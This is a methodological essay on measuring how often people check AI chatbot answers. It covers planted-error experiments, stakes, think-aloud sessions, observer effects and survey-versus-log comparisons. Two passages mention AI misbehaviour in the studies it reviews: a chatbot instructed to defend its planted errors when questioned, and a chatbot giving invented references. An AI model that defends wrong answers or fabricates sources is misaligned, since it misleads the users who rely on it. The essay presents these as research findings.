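The fuller record will also have gaps. If it misses checks that the log misses too, such as those made in the head or on a phone, the log will seem more sensitive than it is and the corrected rate will be too low. Volunteers who agree to have their screens recorded may also check differently from other users. A sensitivity measured among programmers, who often test code outside the chat, shouldn't be applied to people asking about holidays.

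A researcher can test some parts of a record without volunteers by installing a panel's software, opening 100 links from AI summaries, including some beyond the third, and counting how many the analysis identifies. If it identifies 70, the record misses 30% of clicks of that kind. The test takes an afternoon and would show whether the click rate can be trusted, but it doesn't measure how often people check without clicking, which is probably the larger omission.

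## Testing checking in experiments with artificial stakes

In an experiment, researchers know which AI answers are wrong, so they can measure how often people catch errors, which most usage logs don't allow. If software also records the pages participants open, researchers can work out how many wrong answers people checked and how many of those checks revealed the error. They can also randomly give source links to only some participants and see whether the links change what people do.

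To get these benefits, the researcher has to control the situation, which makes it unlike ordinary use. People may then check more or less than they normally would.

### How a quiz differs from ordinary use

Suppose Simon, a management consultant, joins an online experiment during his lunch break. A chatbot helps him with ten trivia questions, and half of its answers are wrong. He gets 10 pence for each correct answer and has a search button next to the chat. That afternoon, he uses a chatbot to find market figures for a client's report. The table shows how features of such experiments are likely to affect his checking.

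| Feature of the experiment | Likely effect on checking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many wrong answers | More | After noticing one error, he suspects others |
| A search button in view | More | It reminds him to check and saves him time |
| An instruction to judge accuracy | More | Checking becomes part of the task |
| Small payments, no later consequences | Less | An error costs him almost nothing |
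| Questions he didn't ask | Less | He is bored and has no use for the answers |
| A fixed fee for taking part | Less | Every check lowers his hourly pay |

Real experiments mix features that encourage checking with features that discourage it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, put a search page beside the chatbot and warned participants that they might earn less if they didn't take the tasks seriously. Both features should encourage checking. But participants had only 15 minutes per task, and one task was to plan a hypothetical trip to Copenhagen.

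An experiment can therefore overstate or understate how often people check. If Simon normally checks 20% of answers, suspicion and the search button might add 25 percentage points in one experiment while boredom and low stakes subtract 10, for a rate of 35%. In a duller quiz with fewer errors, the same influences might add 5 points and subtract 15, for a rate of 10%. A researcher running either experiment couldn't tell from the data whether the rate was too high or too low.

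Frequent errors may also be easier to catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people labelling data, not people reading AI answers. As targets became more common, the labellers missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. If the same holds for AI errors, an experiment in which half the answers are wrong will overstate how well people usually catch errors and how often they reject correct answers.

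Comparing how often randomly assigned groups check is safer than relying on the rates themselves, because both groups face the same boredom and the same stakes. But if the stakes are so low that hardly anyone checks, better source links will seem to have no effect, even if they would help people at work.

### When a check is worth making

A simple rule shows how much the stakes matter. A check is worth making when

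p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, s is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and c is the cost of the check, which is mostly time. With invented numbers, and Simon's time valued at £12 an hour, the rule gives opposite results for his quiz and his report:

| | Quiz question | Figure in the client report |
|---|---|---|
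| Chance of error (p) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the check reveals it (s) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss (L) | 10p | £500 |
| Expected benefit (p × s × L) | 4p | £20 |
| Cost of the check (c) | 15p (45 seconds) | £2 (10 minutes) |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

Only the figure in the report is worth checking, even though the quiz answer is ten times as likely to be wrong. Looking up any quiz answer would cost Simon 15 pence, which is more than he would lose by getting it wrong. Checking the report figure is worthwhile whenever its chance of error is above 0.5%. To make checking worthwhile in the quiz, a researcher would have to offer more than 37.5 pence per question.

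The 45 seconds is close to a measured figure. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong asked 15 people to judge 30 ChatGPT answers about Alzheimer's disease, first without search results and then with ten beside each answer. The average time per answer rose by 43.3 seconds, from 38.7 to 82.0.

The chance that a check reveals an error can be far below 0.8. Two of the 30 answers in Huang and Hong's experiment were wrong, and participants accepted an average of 1.00 of these two without the search results and 1.47 with them. The increase could be due to chance, but the search results showed no sign of helping people spot the errors. They did help people recognise more of the correct answers.

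The rule describes when checking is worthwhile, but people may act differently. Simon doesn't know the real chance of error, so he can act only on his own estimate. The rule also leaves out the possibility that he may look up a quiz answer out of curiosity, or that a poor source may lead him to reject a correct answer.

Researchers seldom explain how they chose the stakes. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 experiments on decisions made with AI, published up to November 2023. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, rarely with a reason for its size, and 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results. The few that varied the payment got different results. In one, rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while in another the amount at stake did not affect their trust in it.

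### Few clicks and satisfied users

Ouyang and Narechania had 12 students ask nine chatbots set questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, or whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more to fight climate change. The students had to judge each answer's accuracy but had no instructions about the references it cited. Hover and click rates for the references stayed below 25% for all nine chatbots, while average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Ouyang and Narechania suggest there may be a "trust gap", in which people accept answers without validating them.

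Low rates of checking are more striking when people are told to judge accuracy, since that instruction should encourage checking. But the students had no use for the answers, and many people already know roughly why leaves change colour. The climate question has no single correct answer to look up. The study also recorded only hovers and clicks on references, so it would have missed a separate web search. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of trust, because someone can like a clear answer and still doubt it.

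The paper's main text also doesn't say whether the click rates are shares of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer and had a click rate of about 12%. If that is a share of answers, students opened a source for about one answer in eight. If it is a share of references, they opened an average of 1.1 sources per answer, which would be a lot of checking. The study had 12 students and used chatbots from July 2025, so the result is only a rough guide to how people use references now.

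### Payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people reject more wrong AI answers when they have a reason to be careful. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven reasoning problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

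One experiment with 450 participants varied payment and feedback together. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of all its answers.

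The experiment can't show whether payment or feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. In the break-even rule, payment increases the loss from an error, while feedback can raise people's estimate of p by teaching them that the chatbot is often wrong. Separating the two effects would take four groups, given payment, feedback, both or neither. This matters to employers because they can pay staff for accuracy, but staff seldom find out straight away whether an AI answer was right.

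Some of the improvement probably had little to do with the chatbot. On a problem that participants had to solve without it, 64.2% of the group with payment and feedback were correct, compared with 42.4% of the others. People who work harder on a problem are more likely to notice that someone else's answer is wrong.

Another experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. They solved fewer problems, but followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%).

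Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they count every wrong AI answer that participants followed as an instance. But their experiments did not measure scrutiny. Online participants were told not to use outside aids, which ruled out independent checks. They could still check an answer in their heads, for example by noticing that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together, but the experiments would not have recorded this.

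People can also reach the tempting answer by themselves. In the first experiment, participants without a chatbot got 54.2% of the problems wrong. Those with a chatbot set to give the wrong answer got 68.5% wrong, 14.3 points more. They consulted it on 52.8% of these problems. If it affected only the problems on which they consulted it, it changed the answer from right to wrong on about 27% of them (14.3 / 52.8). Yet participants gave its wrong answer on about 80% of them. In most of those cases, they would probably have got the problem wrong anyway. Some may have worked out "10 cents" first and taken the chatbot's matching answer as confirmation, in which case they did check, but the check failed.

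### An AI that was nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions on which people were less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The AI model was wrong almost every time. In one of the experiments that did not pay people for accuracy, they declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 3% when they could consult it.

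*I put ChatGPT to the test*, in Tom's Guide, appears to describe this study, since the design is the same, but attributes it to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. The authors work in Paris, Rome and Milan, and *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, in The Next Web, names them correctly.

When accuracy didn't affect their pay, participants lost nothing by copying an answer they doubted. But many seem to have believed the AI. In the experiment that asked about confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at an average of 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

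Three of the experiments also tested payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Each cell in the table shows the result without payment, then with it.

| Experiment | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment explained once | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% |
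| AI on request, reminder at each question | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% |
| AI shown automatically, reminder at each question | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% |

In all three experiments, people who had AI got more answers right with payment than without it, but still far fewer than people who had no AI. With payment, they also consulted the AI less when they had the choice. In the experiment with reminders, they consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

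This shows that payment made people rely less on the AI, but not that it made them check more, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere. If payment had led many people to use a search engine, the groups without AI should also have got more answers right, but this happened in only one of the three experiments. People who had AI may mostly have relied on their own memory instead.

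Accepting the AI's answer was also reasonable, given what people believed. Because the reward and the penalty were equal, people could expect to gain by answering whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Average confidence among paid participants with AI was about 74 out of 100. They had less to gain from checking, even though replacing a wrong answer with a correct one was worth 20 cents. For someone who thought the AI had a 26% chance of being wrong, a check that worked 80% of the time was worth 0.26 × 0.8 × 20, or about 4 cents, which is the pay for about 12 seconds of searching at $12 an hour.

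Their belief was badly wrong, but only because the researchers had chosen questions that this model got wrong. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered all but the hardest question correctly. People who are used to such models had some reason to expect a good answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often they accept errors from an AI that is usually right.

### Accepting a wrong answer after checking it

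Neither Shaw and Nave's experiments nor Marcoccia and colleagues' give a rate of checking, because someone who accepts a wrong answer may have checked it first. Suppose participants in another experiment receive 100 wrong answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not checked | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

People checked 50 of the 100 wrong answers, but 30 of those checks failed to reveal the error, perhaps because the person found a page with the same mistake. People also rejected ten answers on a hunch, without checking. If the researcher had recorded only the final answers, the data would show that people accepted 70% of the wrong answers. The researcher could not conclude from this that people checked the other 30%, because the rate of checking could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

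Liu and colleagues logged how 77 people clicked, scrolled, typed and pasted while working with a chatbot, then measured how much the chatbot's planted errors affected their work. In a task that involved ranking survival equipment, some of those who relied on the chatbot most paused for a long time, wrote to it, and then adopted its ranking. Liu and colleagues interpret this as hesitation followed by trust. Someone who saw only the final rankings could not tell these people from those who copied the chatbot without thinking.

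Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stick to its errors and justify them if asked, so a follow-up question was almost useless as a check. Outside the experiment, the same question could have caught some errors, because an ordinary chatbot might have corrected itself.

Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't prove that a check succeeded either. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer the remaining 7.1% of the time.

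Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies they compared examined reliance, but only six examined checking. Blanchard et al. recommend recording attempted and successful checks separately.

### Making experiments more like ordinary use

One remedy for boredom is to let participants bring questions they need answered that week. They then have a reason to care and already know how a mistake would affect them. People given set tasks have to imagine those stakes. One participant in Liu and colleagues' study, who relied little on the chatbot, said, "I try to imagine if I truly travel to Copenhagen".

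Researchers give up some control when participants use their own questions. They don't know in advance which answers will be wrong, so experts have to grade them afterwards. Planting errors is also hard to justify when someone may act on the answer, especially in medicine or finance. A compromise is to let participants choose from a list of everyday questions, as Dabran-Zivan and colleagues did for half of their comparison of Google and a chatbot.

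A realistic error rate avoids making people unusually suspicious, but it requires more participants. If 200 people each get 20 answers and half are wrong, there are 2,000 responses to errors. If 5% are wrong, there are only 200. If people catch 30% of those, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Huang and Hong's error rate of 2 in 30 was fairly realistic, but with 15 participants, their results on wrong answers come from only 30 judgements about two statements.

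A cheaper option is to give every participant several correct answers followed by one wrong answer, and to analyse only their response to the wrong one. Participants have not yet seen the chatbot fail, so the experiment itself has given them little reason to be suspicious. Researchers could also randomly assign groups to different error rates to measure how much the error rate affects checking.

Researchers can also make the consequences larger and delay them. Participants could use a chatbot to choose a £50 gadget, which they will receive in the post. Anyone who accepts a wrong answer about whether it works with their phone will end up with something they can't use. If participants have several days to decide, they can ask a friend or look at the manual, as they might at home. The researcher then needs a way to learn about those checks, such as a short questionnaire when participants place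 the order.

Researchers should also remove the search button, unless the product under study has one. People can instead use their own browser while software records the pages they open, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, although knowing about the software may affect what they do.

Field trials are the most realistic tests, because people do their normal work and the errors are the AI's own. Blanchard and colleagues found few such trials. Their comparison includes a field experiment with management consultants that used some tasks beyond the AI's abilities. It also includes a randomized study of ten medical scenarios, in which 1,298 people used either a chatbot or their usual resources. The chatbots' errors arose naturally, but the stakes were still artificial because the patients were fictional.

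Simon's firm could run a trial in which a random half of its consultants get a chatbot that shows the supporting passage beside every figure. The other half would keep the ordinary version, which only links to its sources. The firm would log how often people opened a source, and analysts would later verify a random sample of figures from the finished reports. The main result would be the share of wrong figures in each group's reports, because the log would miss checks made by reading the passage beside a figure.

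Such a trial has to be large. If 4% of the figures were wrong with the ordinary chatbot and 2% with the new one, the analysts would need to verify about 1,140 figures from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if some consultants were much more careful than others, because figures from the same person would then not be independent. Even a clear result would not show whether consultants had checked more figures or had become better at spotting the wrong ones.

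## Watching people check without changing what they do

The trial at Simon's firm could not show what the consultants checked in their heads. A think-aloud session can, because people say what they are thinking as they work.

Suppose Nadia, a museum curator, is writing a label for an old clock. She shares her screen with a researcher and asks a chatbot about the clockmaker. "It says he opened his workshop in 1840," she says. "That can't be right, because the clock is from 1822." The chatbot also names the man who trained him. "I'd normally look that up," she says, "but it won't fit on the label anyway." A log of the chat would contain only her question and the answer. The researcher also knows that Nadia caught an error from memory and why she didn't check the other claim.

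Most of what people say is less useful. *Combining concurrent think aloud protocols and eye tracking* cites an earlier study in which at least 77% of remarks concerned things an eye tracker could easily have shown. Silence is hard to interpret. If Nadia reads an answer and moves on without a word, she may have judged it plausible or not judged it at all.

### How a session can change checking

Nadia may check more simply because someone can see her. Most people approve of checking, so being watched should raise the observed rate.

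Talking could make a participant check more or less often. It takes time and attention that she might otherwise use for checking. But if she has to explain why she accepted an answer, she may realise she has no good reason and look it up.

The researcher's questions can also reveal the topic. Once Nadia has heard "How do you know that's right?", she will probably check the next answer, so questions should raise the rate of checking too. *Talking About Thinking Aloud* reports interviews with nine practitioners who question people during a task. One difficulty they described was that questioning can make people overly reflective.

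### Talking and explaining

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued that thinking aloud has little effect on how people do a task if they only voice thoughts they already have. In this classic form, the researcher says almost nothing except "keep talking". In the relaxed form, which is more common in tests of websites and software, the researcher also asks people for reasons and opinions, which prompts thoughts they might not otherwise have had.

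Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this distinction in a 2011 meta-analysis of experiments that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) summarises the results. In 47 studies with up to 1,995 participants, merely voicing thoughts made people slower but did not otherwise affect their performance. In another 27 studies with up to 875 participants, people also had to explain themselves, which changed their performance, often for the better.

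Hertzum and Holmegaard say explaining accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. That seems too high, and may come from misreading a correlation of 0.24, which would account for only about 6% (0.24²). Either way, the studies measured task performance, which can stay the same even when people check more or less than usual.

Even classic thinking aloud may have some effect when people switch between tasks. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break number codes, half of them while thinking aloud, and found no overall difference in how many codes the two groups solved. But when a visual signal kept interrupting them, the people thinking aloud solved 63% of the codes and the others solved 39%. The people thinking aloud also took slightly longer to deal with interruptions (3.7 seconds against 3.4). Leaving a chatbot to look something up is also a switch between tasks, though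 people choose when to make it. The difference in codes solved is weak evidence, because it did not appear with the other kinds of interruption.

*Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) reports an experiment with websites, which is closer to checking. It compared both forms of thinking aloud with working in silence. The classic form had little effect except to make the tasks take longer. With the relaxed form, people also navigated more within and between pages and found the work more demanding. A researcher who counted page visits as checks might therefore record more checking just because people were explaining themselves.

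According to MeasuringU, a research firm that studies how people use websites and software, the experiment had only eight participants. Tasks took about 37% longer with the classic form and 85% longer with the relaxed form. The relaxed form always came in the second session, when even the silent tasks took longer, so the order may explain part of the difference between the two forms.

MeasuringU also reviewed four other experiments, with conflicting results. In one, people who thought aloud were 43% faster and made fewer errors. In another, with 80 participants, there was no significant difference in time. In MeasuringU's own experiment, with no researcher present, thinking aloud made tasks take about 20% longer. At that pace, Nadia would get through 25 answers in the time she normally takes for 30. She would check fewer answers in the session, but the share she checks wouldn't necessarily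 change.

### Being watched

Researchers often call reactivity the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where output rose among closely supervised workers in the 1920s and 1930s. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure it, all but one in the health sciences.

In eight of these studies, people were watched or knew that someone was studying them. The combined odds ratio was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.41. If people check 25% of AI answers when alone, this would raise the rate to about 29%, with an interval from about 26% to 32%. In six studies of people who only answered questions about their behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.07, which would raise the 25% to about 26%.

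Effects vary widely around this average. When staff in intensive care units knew that someone was observing their hand hygiene, their use of hand rub was 45%, compared with 29% during secret observation ten months earlier. This difference may be partly an artefact, because the observers used different procedures in the two periods. In another intensive care unit, hand hygiene rose by eight percentage points in each of two announced observation periods. Like checking an AI answer, cleaning one's hands is a small, frequent act that people approve of but skip when busy, so the effect of observation on checking may also be larger than the average suggests.

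Being watched did not make obstetricians better at estimating a baby's weight before birth. About 68% of their estimates were close to the birth weight whether or not they knew about the study. If the same holds for checking, people who are being watched would attempt more checks than usual, but each check would be no more likely to reveal an error.

McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that its size can't be predicted with any confidence. None of their studies concerned AI, so the 29% only illustrates how large the effect might be.

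### Sixteen academics at work

Visani Scozzi and colleagues, of City St George's, University of London, used relaxed thinking aloud with the 16 academics in their study, asking them what they were doing and why. The academics worked on tasks they had already planned to do with AI, using whichever tool they liked. After the half-hour task, they filled in a short questionnaire and had a 15-minute interview.

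People checked different things depending on the task. Those looking for literature looked closely at whether the suggested papers were relevant and credible. Two of the three looking for research ideas did not verify the sources, and one of them explained, "It's the idea that counts". Those summarising papers checked some of the summary when they knew the paper, but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers, where they were less likely to notice an error.

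A log would not show some of the reasons people had for not checking. Six academics noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model, but decided that it "amounts to the same thing". A researcher with only a log might have concluded that the academic had missed the error. Six people also postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work.

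Many of the academics left the chatbot to check its answers, with mixed results:

- One searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from ChatGPT's answer, and found nothing. He or she then removed the word "theory" and found the passage. Similar searches failed for others, partly because the chatbot had reworded the source.
- One asked for sources three times. The chatbot gave invented references in a convincing academic format, and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant.
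- One opened a paper on a research site that wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The chatbot had called it a study, but the academic believed the label and rejected the paper.
- One checked a quotation, found its two halves in the same paragraph of the source, and then accepted the next two quotations unchecked.

The third case shows that a check can introduce an error as well as remove one. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe such cases in detail but do not report what share of answers the academics checked or what share of errors they caught.

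Several features of the study could have increased checking. Many of the academics saw verification as part of academic rigour, a fellow researcher was watching them, and they had to explain their actions. Before the session, they sent in two or three possible tasks, and the researchers required one that gave them a chance to verify something. That requirement probably led to more checking than a random sample of their AI use would have shown, though not through reactivity. The half-hour limit had the opposite effect because it left out postponed checks, although the researchers warn that those may never happen.

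Using the academics' own tasks made the study less artificial than a quiz with planted errors, which they might have had little reason to care about. Disguising the study's purpose may also have reduced how much they changed their behavior because they were being watched, and nobody objected when the researchers revealed it. But an academic who had just explained why she opened a source could have guessed the topic. No comparison group worked silently, so the size of any effect is unknown.

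Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud also missed most of the quick decisions not to verify, so the reasons they collected come mainly from decisions people thought about. If people accept most unchecked answers without any thought, a list of stated reasons will make them seem more deliberate than they are.

### Remedies and their costs

Nadia could work in silence while software records her screen, then watch the recording and explain what she was thinking. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) combined 29 studies that compared this method with talking during the task. People completed about the same share of tasks either way, but worked somewhat faster in silence. Researchers recorded both groups, so the comparison doesn't measure how being watched affected them.

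Having people comment afterwards makes sessions longer. In one test of a healthcare system, the average length rose from 50 minutes to 87. Watching their own mistakes can also upset people. In a study of frail older people, the researchers stopped three of five sessions for this reason. The commentary should come after all the tasks, because people who commented after each one worked more slowly and made more errors.

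People may also misremember what they did. One study compared people's later comments with a record of their eye movements, and 88% of the screen items they mentioned matched the record. This suggests their comments about where they looked were mostly accurate, but eye tracking cannot show whether they remembered why they accepted an answer or made up a reason afterwards.

Another option is to leave people alone with the recording software. *What Do Thinking-Aloud Participants Say?* (Hertzum, Borlund and Kristoffersen, 2015) compared seven people who thought aloud with a researcher in the room to seven who did so without one. The two groups said largely similar things. The drawback is that nobody is there to ask what a puzzling remark meant.

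Concealing the study's purpose, as Visani Scozzi and colleagues did, requires ethical approval and a debriefing. The researcher also has to save questions about checking until the end, when people may have forgotten their reasons. Even then, being watched may change what people do. McCambridge and colleagues describe a study of ten paediatricians who thought the research was about communication, not antibiotics. The paediatricians prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 17% of viral cases when observed and 46% when not. McCambridge and colleagues thought the data were probably biased, but people who don't know the topic may still be more careful in general when watched.

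A long settling-in period gives people time to get used to being watched. When researchers sat in on consultations at outpatient clinics, the quality of care that patients reported rose by 13%, then returned to its earlier level after 10 to 15 consultations. If people got used to screen recording at the same rate, researchers could discard each person's first 15 AI answers. A half-hour session might end before then, so researchers usually need to record for days or weeks. Longer recording costs more, raises greater privacy concerns, and may put off people who use AI for confidential work.

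### Measuring the effect with a silent group

Unlike these remedies, a silent comparison group lets researchers measure how much a think-aloud session changes checking. Suppose researchers recruit 120 people with tasks of their own and randomly assign half to think aloud and answer questions while the other half work in silence. In both groups, a researcher watches each person's screen and the same software records it.

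The researchers count only checks visible on the screen, because only the group that talked could mention checks they made in their heads. People in that group checked 38% of answers on average, compared with 26% in the silent group, so thinking aloud and answering questions raised the rate by an estimated 12 percentage points.

If individual rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is

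25 × √(1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 4.6 points

The margin of error is therefore about 9 points, and the real effect could be anywhere from 3 to 21 points.

Two more groups of 60 would allow the researchers to estimate the three observer effects separately:

| Group | Answers checked | Difference from next row | Likely cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, thinking aloud, answering questions | 38% | 8 points | The questions |
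| Watched, thinking aloud, told only to "keep talking" | 30% | 4 points | Talking |
| Watched, silent | 26% | 5 points | Being watched |
| Alone and silent, after three weeks of recording | 21% | | |

Each difference again has a margin of error of about 9 points, so none of the three is clearly different from zero. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 530 people per group. Most teams could recruit only enough people to measure the combined effect.

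Even the people in the last row know that they are in a study. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets meant to encourage flu vaccination. Vaccination rose both with and without them, while public health data indicated a decrease. The researchers wondered whether the trial itself had affected both groups, since comparing the groups could not reveal a change they shared.

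Using the 12 points to correct another study is also risky. Suppose a second team runs similar think-aloud sessions without a silent group and finds that people checked 50% of answers. Subtracting 12 points gives 38%. But if thinking aloud multiplies the rate instead of adding a fixed amount, the corrected figure is 50% × 26/38, or about 34%. The first team's results cannot show which is right, and the effect may differ for the second team's participants.

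## Comparing what the same people say and do

Surveys, logs and experiments on checking usually involve different people, so comparing their results can't show whether the people who say they check are the ones who do. A paired study can show this because it records what each person says and does.

Suppose researchers ask 200 office workers at the end of a day whether they compared any of that day's chatbot answers with a web page. Software has recorded the pages they opened, and the researchers have worked out in which visits the workers were checking an answer. Of the 200, 120 say they checked and 80 have a recorded check, but only 50 are in both groups.

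| | Record shows a check | Record shows no check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they checked | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Say they did not | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The claimed rate is 60% and the observed rate is 40%, so the reporting gap is 20 percentage points. However, the statement conflicts with the record for 100 people, half the sample. Seventy say they checked when the record shows no check, and 30 say they didn't when the record shows one. These errors partly cancel out, leaving a gap of (70 − 30) / 200 = 20 points. The gap would be the same if 40 people falsely said they checked and everyone else reported accurately.

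### Agreement beyond chance

The other 100 people, or 50%, gave answers that match the record. If answers were unrelated to behaviour, 40% of the 120 who say they checked (48 people) would have a check on record, and 60% of the 80 who say they didn't (another 48) would not. Answers would then match the record for 96 people, or 48%, by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance:

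kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.50 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.04. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The record shows a check for 42% of the people who say they checked and 38% of those who say they didn't, so an employer who used the answers to decide which staff to train would do little better than choosing at random.

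The gap between the two totals does not determine how many people's answers match their records. In each row below, 120 people say they checked and 80 have a recorded check, but the number of people in both groups varies.

| People in both groups | Gap | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 points | 80% | 0.62 |
| 65 | 20 points | 65% | 0.33 |
| 50 | 20 points | 50% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 20 points | 20% | −0.54 |

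The gap can also be zero when people's answers match the record no better than chance. If 80 of 200 people say they checked, the record shows a check for 80, and 32 people are in both groups, the gap and kappa are both zero.

Average bias and individual accuracy are therefore separate findings that matter for different purposes. A firm that wants to know how much AI output its staff leave unchecked needs the average bias to adjust the claimed rate. A researcher who wants to know whether people who trust chatbots check less needs accurate answers from individuals, because random errors would tend to hide a real relationship. If trusting people also exaggerated how much they check more than others did, the errors could hide or even reverse the relationship.

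Kappa can mislead when nearly everyone checks. Suppose 190 of the 200 people say they checked, the record shows a check for 190, and 181 are in both groups. Statement and record agree for 91% of people, but kappa is only 0.05, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Researchers should therefore publish the four counts, so that readers can work out any of these statistics.

### What a conflict can mean

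Victor, one of the 70, says he checked, but the record shows no check. He may be exaggerating, or he may have looked the answer up on his phone. Amina, one of the 30, says she didn't check, but the record shows she opened a page the chatbot had cited. She may have forgotten, or she may have opened the page only to download a form, in which case the researchers were wrong to count her visit as a check.

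Missed checks can explain why Victor reported a check that the record doesn't show, but not why Amina denied one that it does show. Suppose that 120 of 200 people checked, everyone reports accurately, and the software misses half of the checkers. The record then shows a check for only 60 people. Missed checks alone produce a gap of 30 points, agreement of 70% and a kappa of 0.44, but nobody denies a check that the record shows. When many people do, as 30 of the 80 who reported no check do in the main example, researchers have to look for another cause, such as forgetting, a different idea of what counts as a check, or visits that tested nothing.

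A correction for missed and false checks, like the one for usage logs, can improve the estimate for the group, but it cannot identify which people's records are wrong.

### The same acts over the same period

The statement and the record also have to cover the same period. Researchers might ask people whether they usually check AI answers, then record whether they check six answers in one afternoon. Someone who checks one answer in ten, at random, has a 53% chance of checking none of the six (0.9⁶), and someone who checks three in ten still has a 12% chance. Both could truthfully say they sometimes check. A short record will therefore make some honest people seem to exaggerate, even if it gives the right average for the group.

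The question also has to cover the same acts that the software records. If the software records only web pages, the researchers could ask, "Did you open a web page on this computer to find out whether the answer was correct?" A separate question can cover phones, colleagues and paper, but the researchers should leave its answers out of the comparison because the software doesn't record those checks.

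### Paired studies from before chatbots

Researchers compared what people say and do about verifying websites before chatbots became common. In *The Role of Site Features, User Attributes, and Information Verification Behaviors*, Flanagin and Metzger (2007) studied how 574 people judged the credibility of news, shopping, special-interest and personal websites. People who reported verifying more tended to verify less when observed. Estrada (2007) describes this work differently in *UCSB Communication Professors Study Credibility and Contemporary Media*, an article from the researchers' university. She writes that people generally reported verifying information, but observation suggested that they did not.

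The article describes average bias, while the negative relationship concerns how accurately individuals report their own checking. If everyone had exaggerated by the same amount, the bias would have been large, but the people who reported checking the most would still have checked the most.

Forgetting and careless answers would normally weaken a positive relationship, not turn it negative. Experience might explain the negative relationship, since Flanagin and Metzger also found that people with more experience of the web reported more verification. If these people judged sites quickly, in ways an observer couldn't see, they would show less verification despite reporting more. The relationship may also have been slight, since in a sample of 574 even a correlation of −0.09 is statistically significant.

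Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010), in *Trust Online*, compared survey answers with behaviour on the open web. They surveyed 1,060 first-year students at the University of Illinois, Chicago, then observed 102 of them individually. A researcher sat beside each student and read out a dozen tasks, such as finding a map of Darwin's voyage or advising a friend who needed emergency contraception. The students could use any website and take as long as they liked, and they talked as they worked. The researchers told them only that the study was about how people find information online.

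In the survey, Hargittai and colleagues asked the students how often they looked for other sources to validate information for school work. The 102 students' answers averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). During the session, which lasted 47 minutes on average, 48% compared one site with another at least once. The researchers found no relationship between the survey answers and the behaviour.

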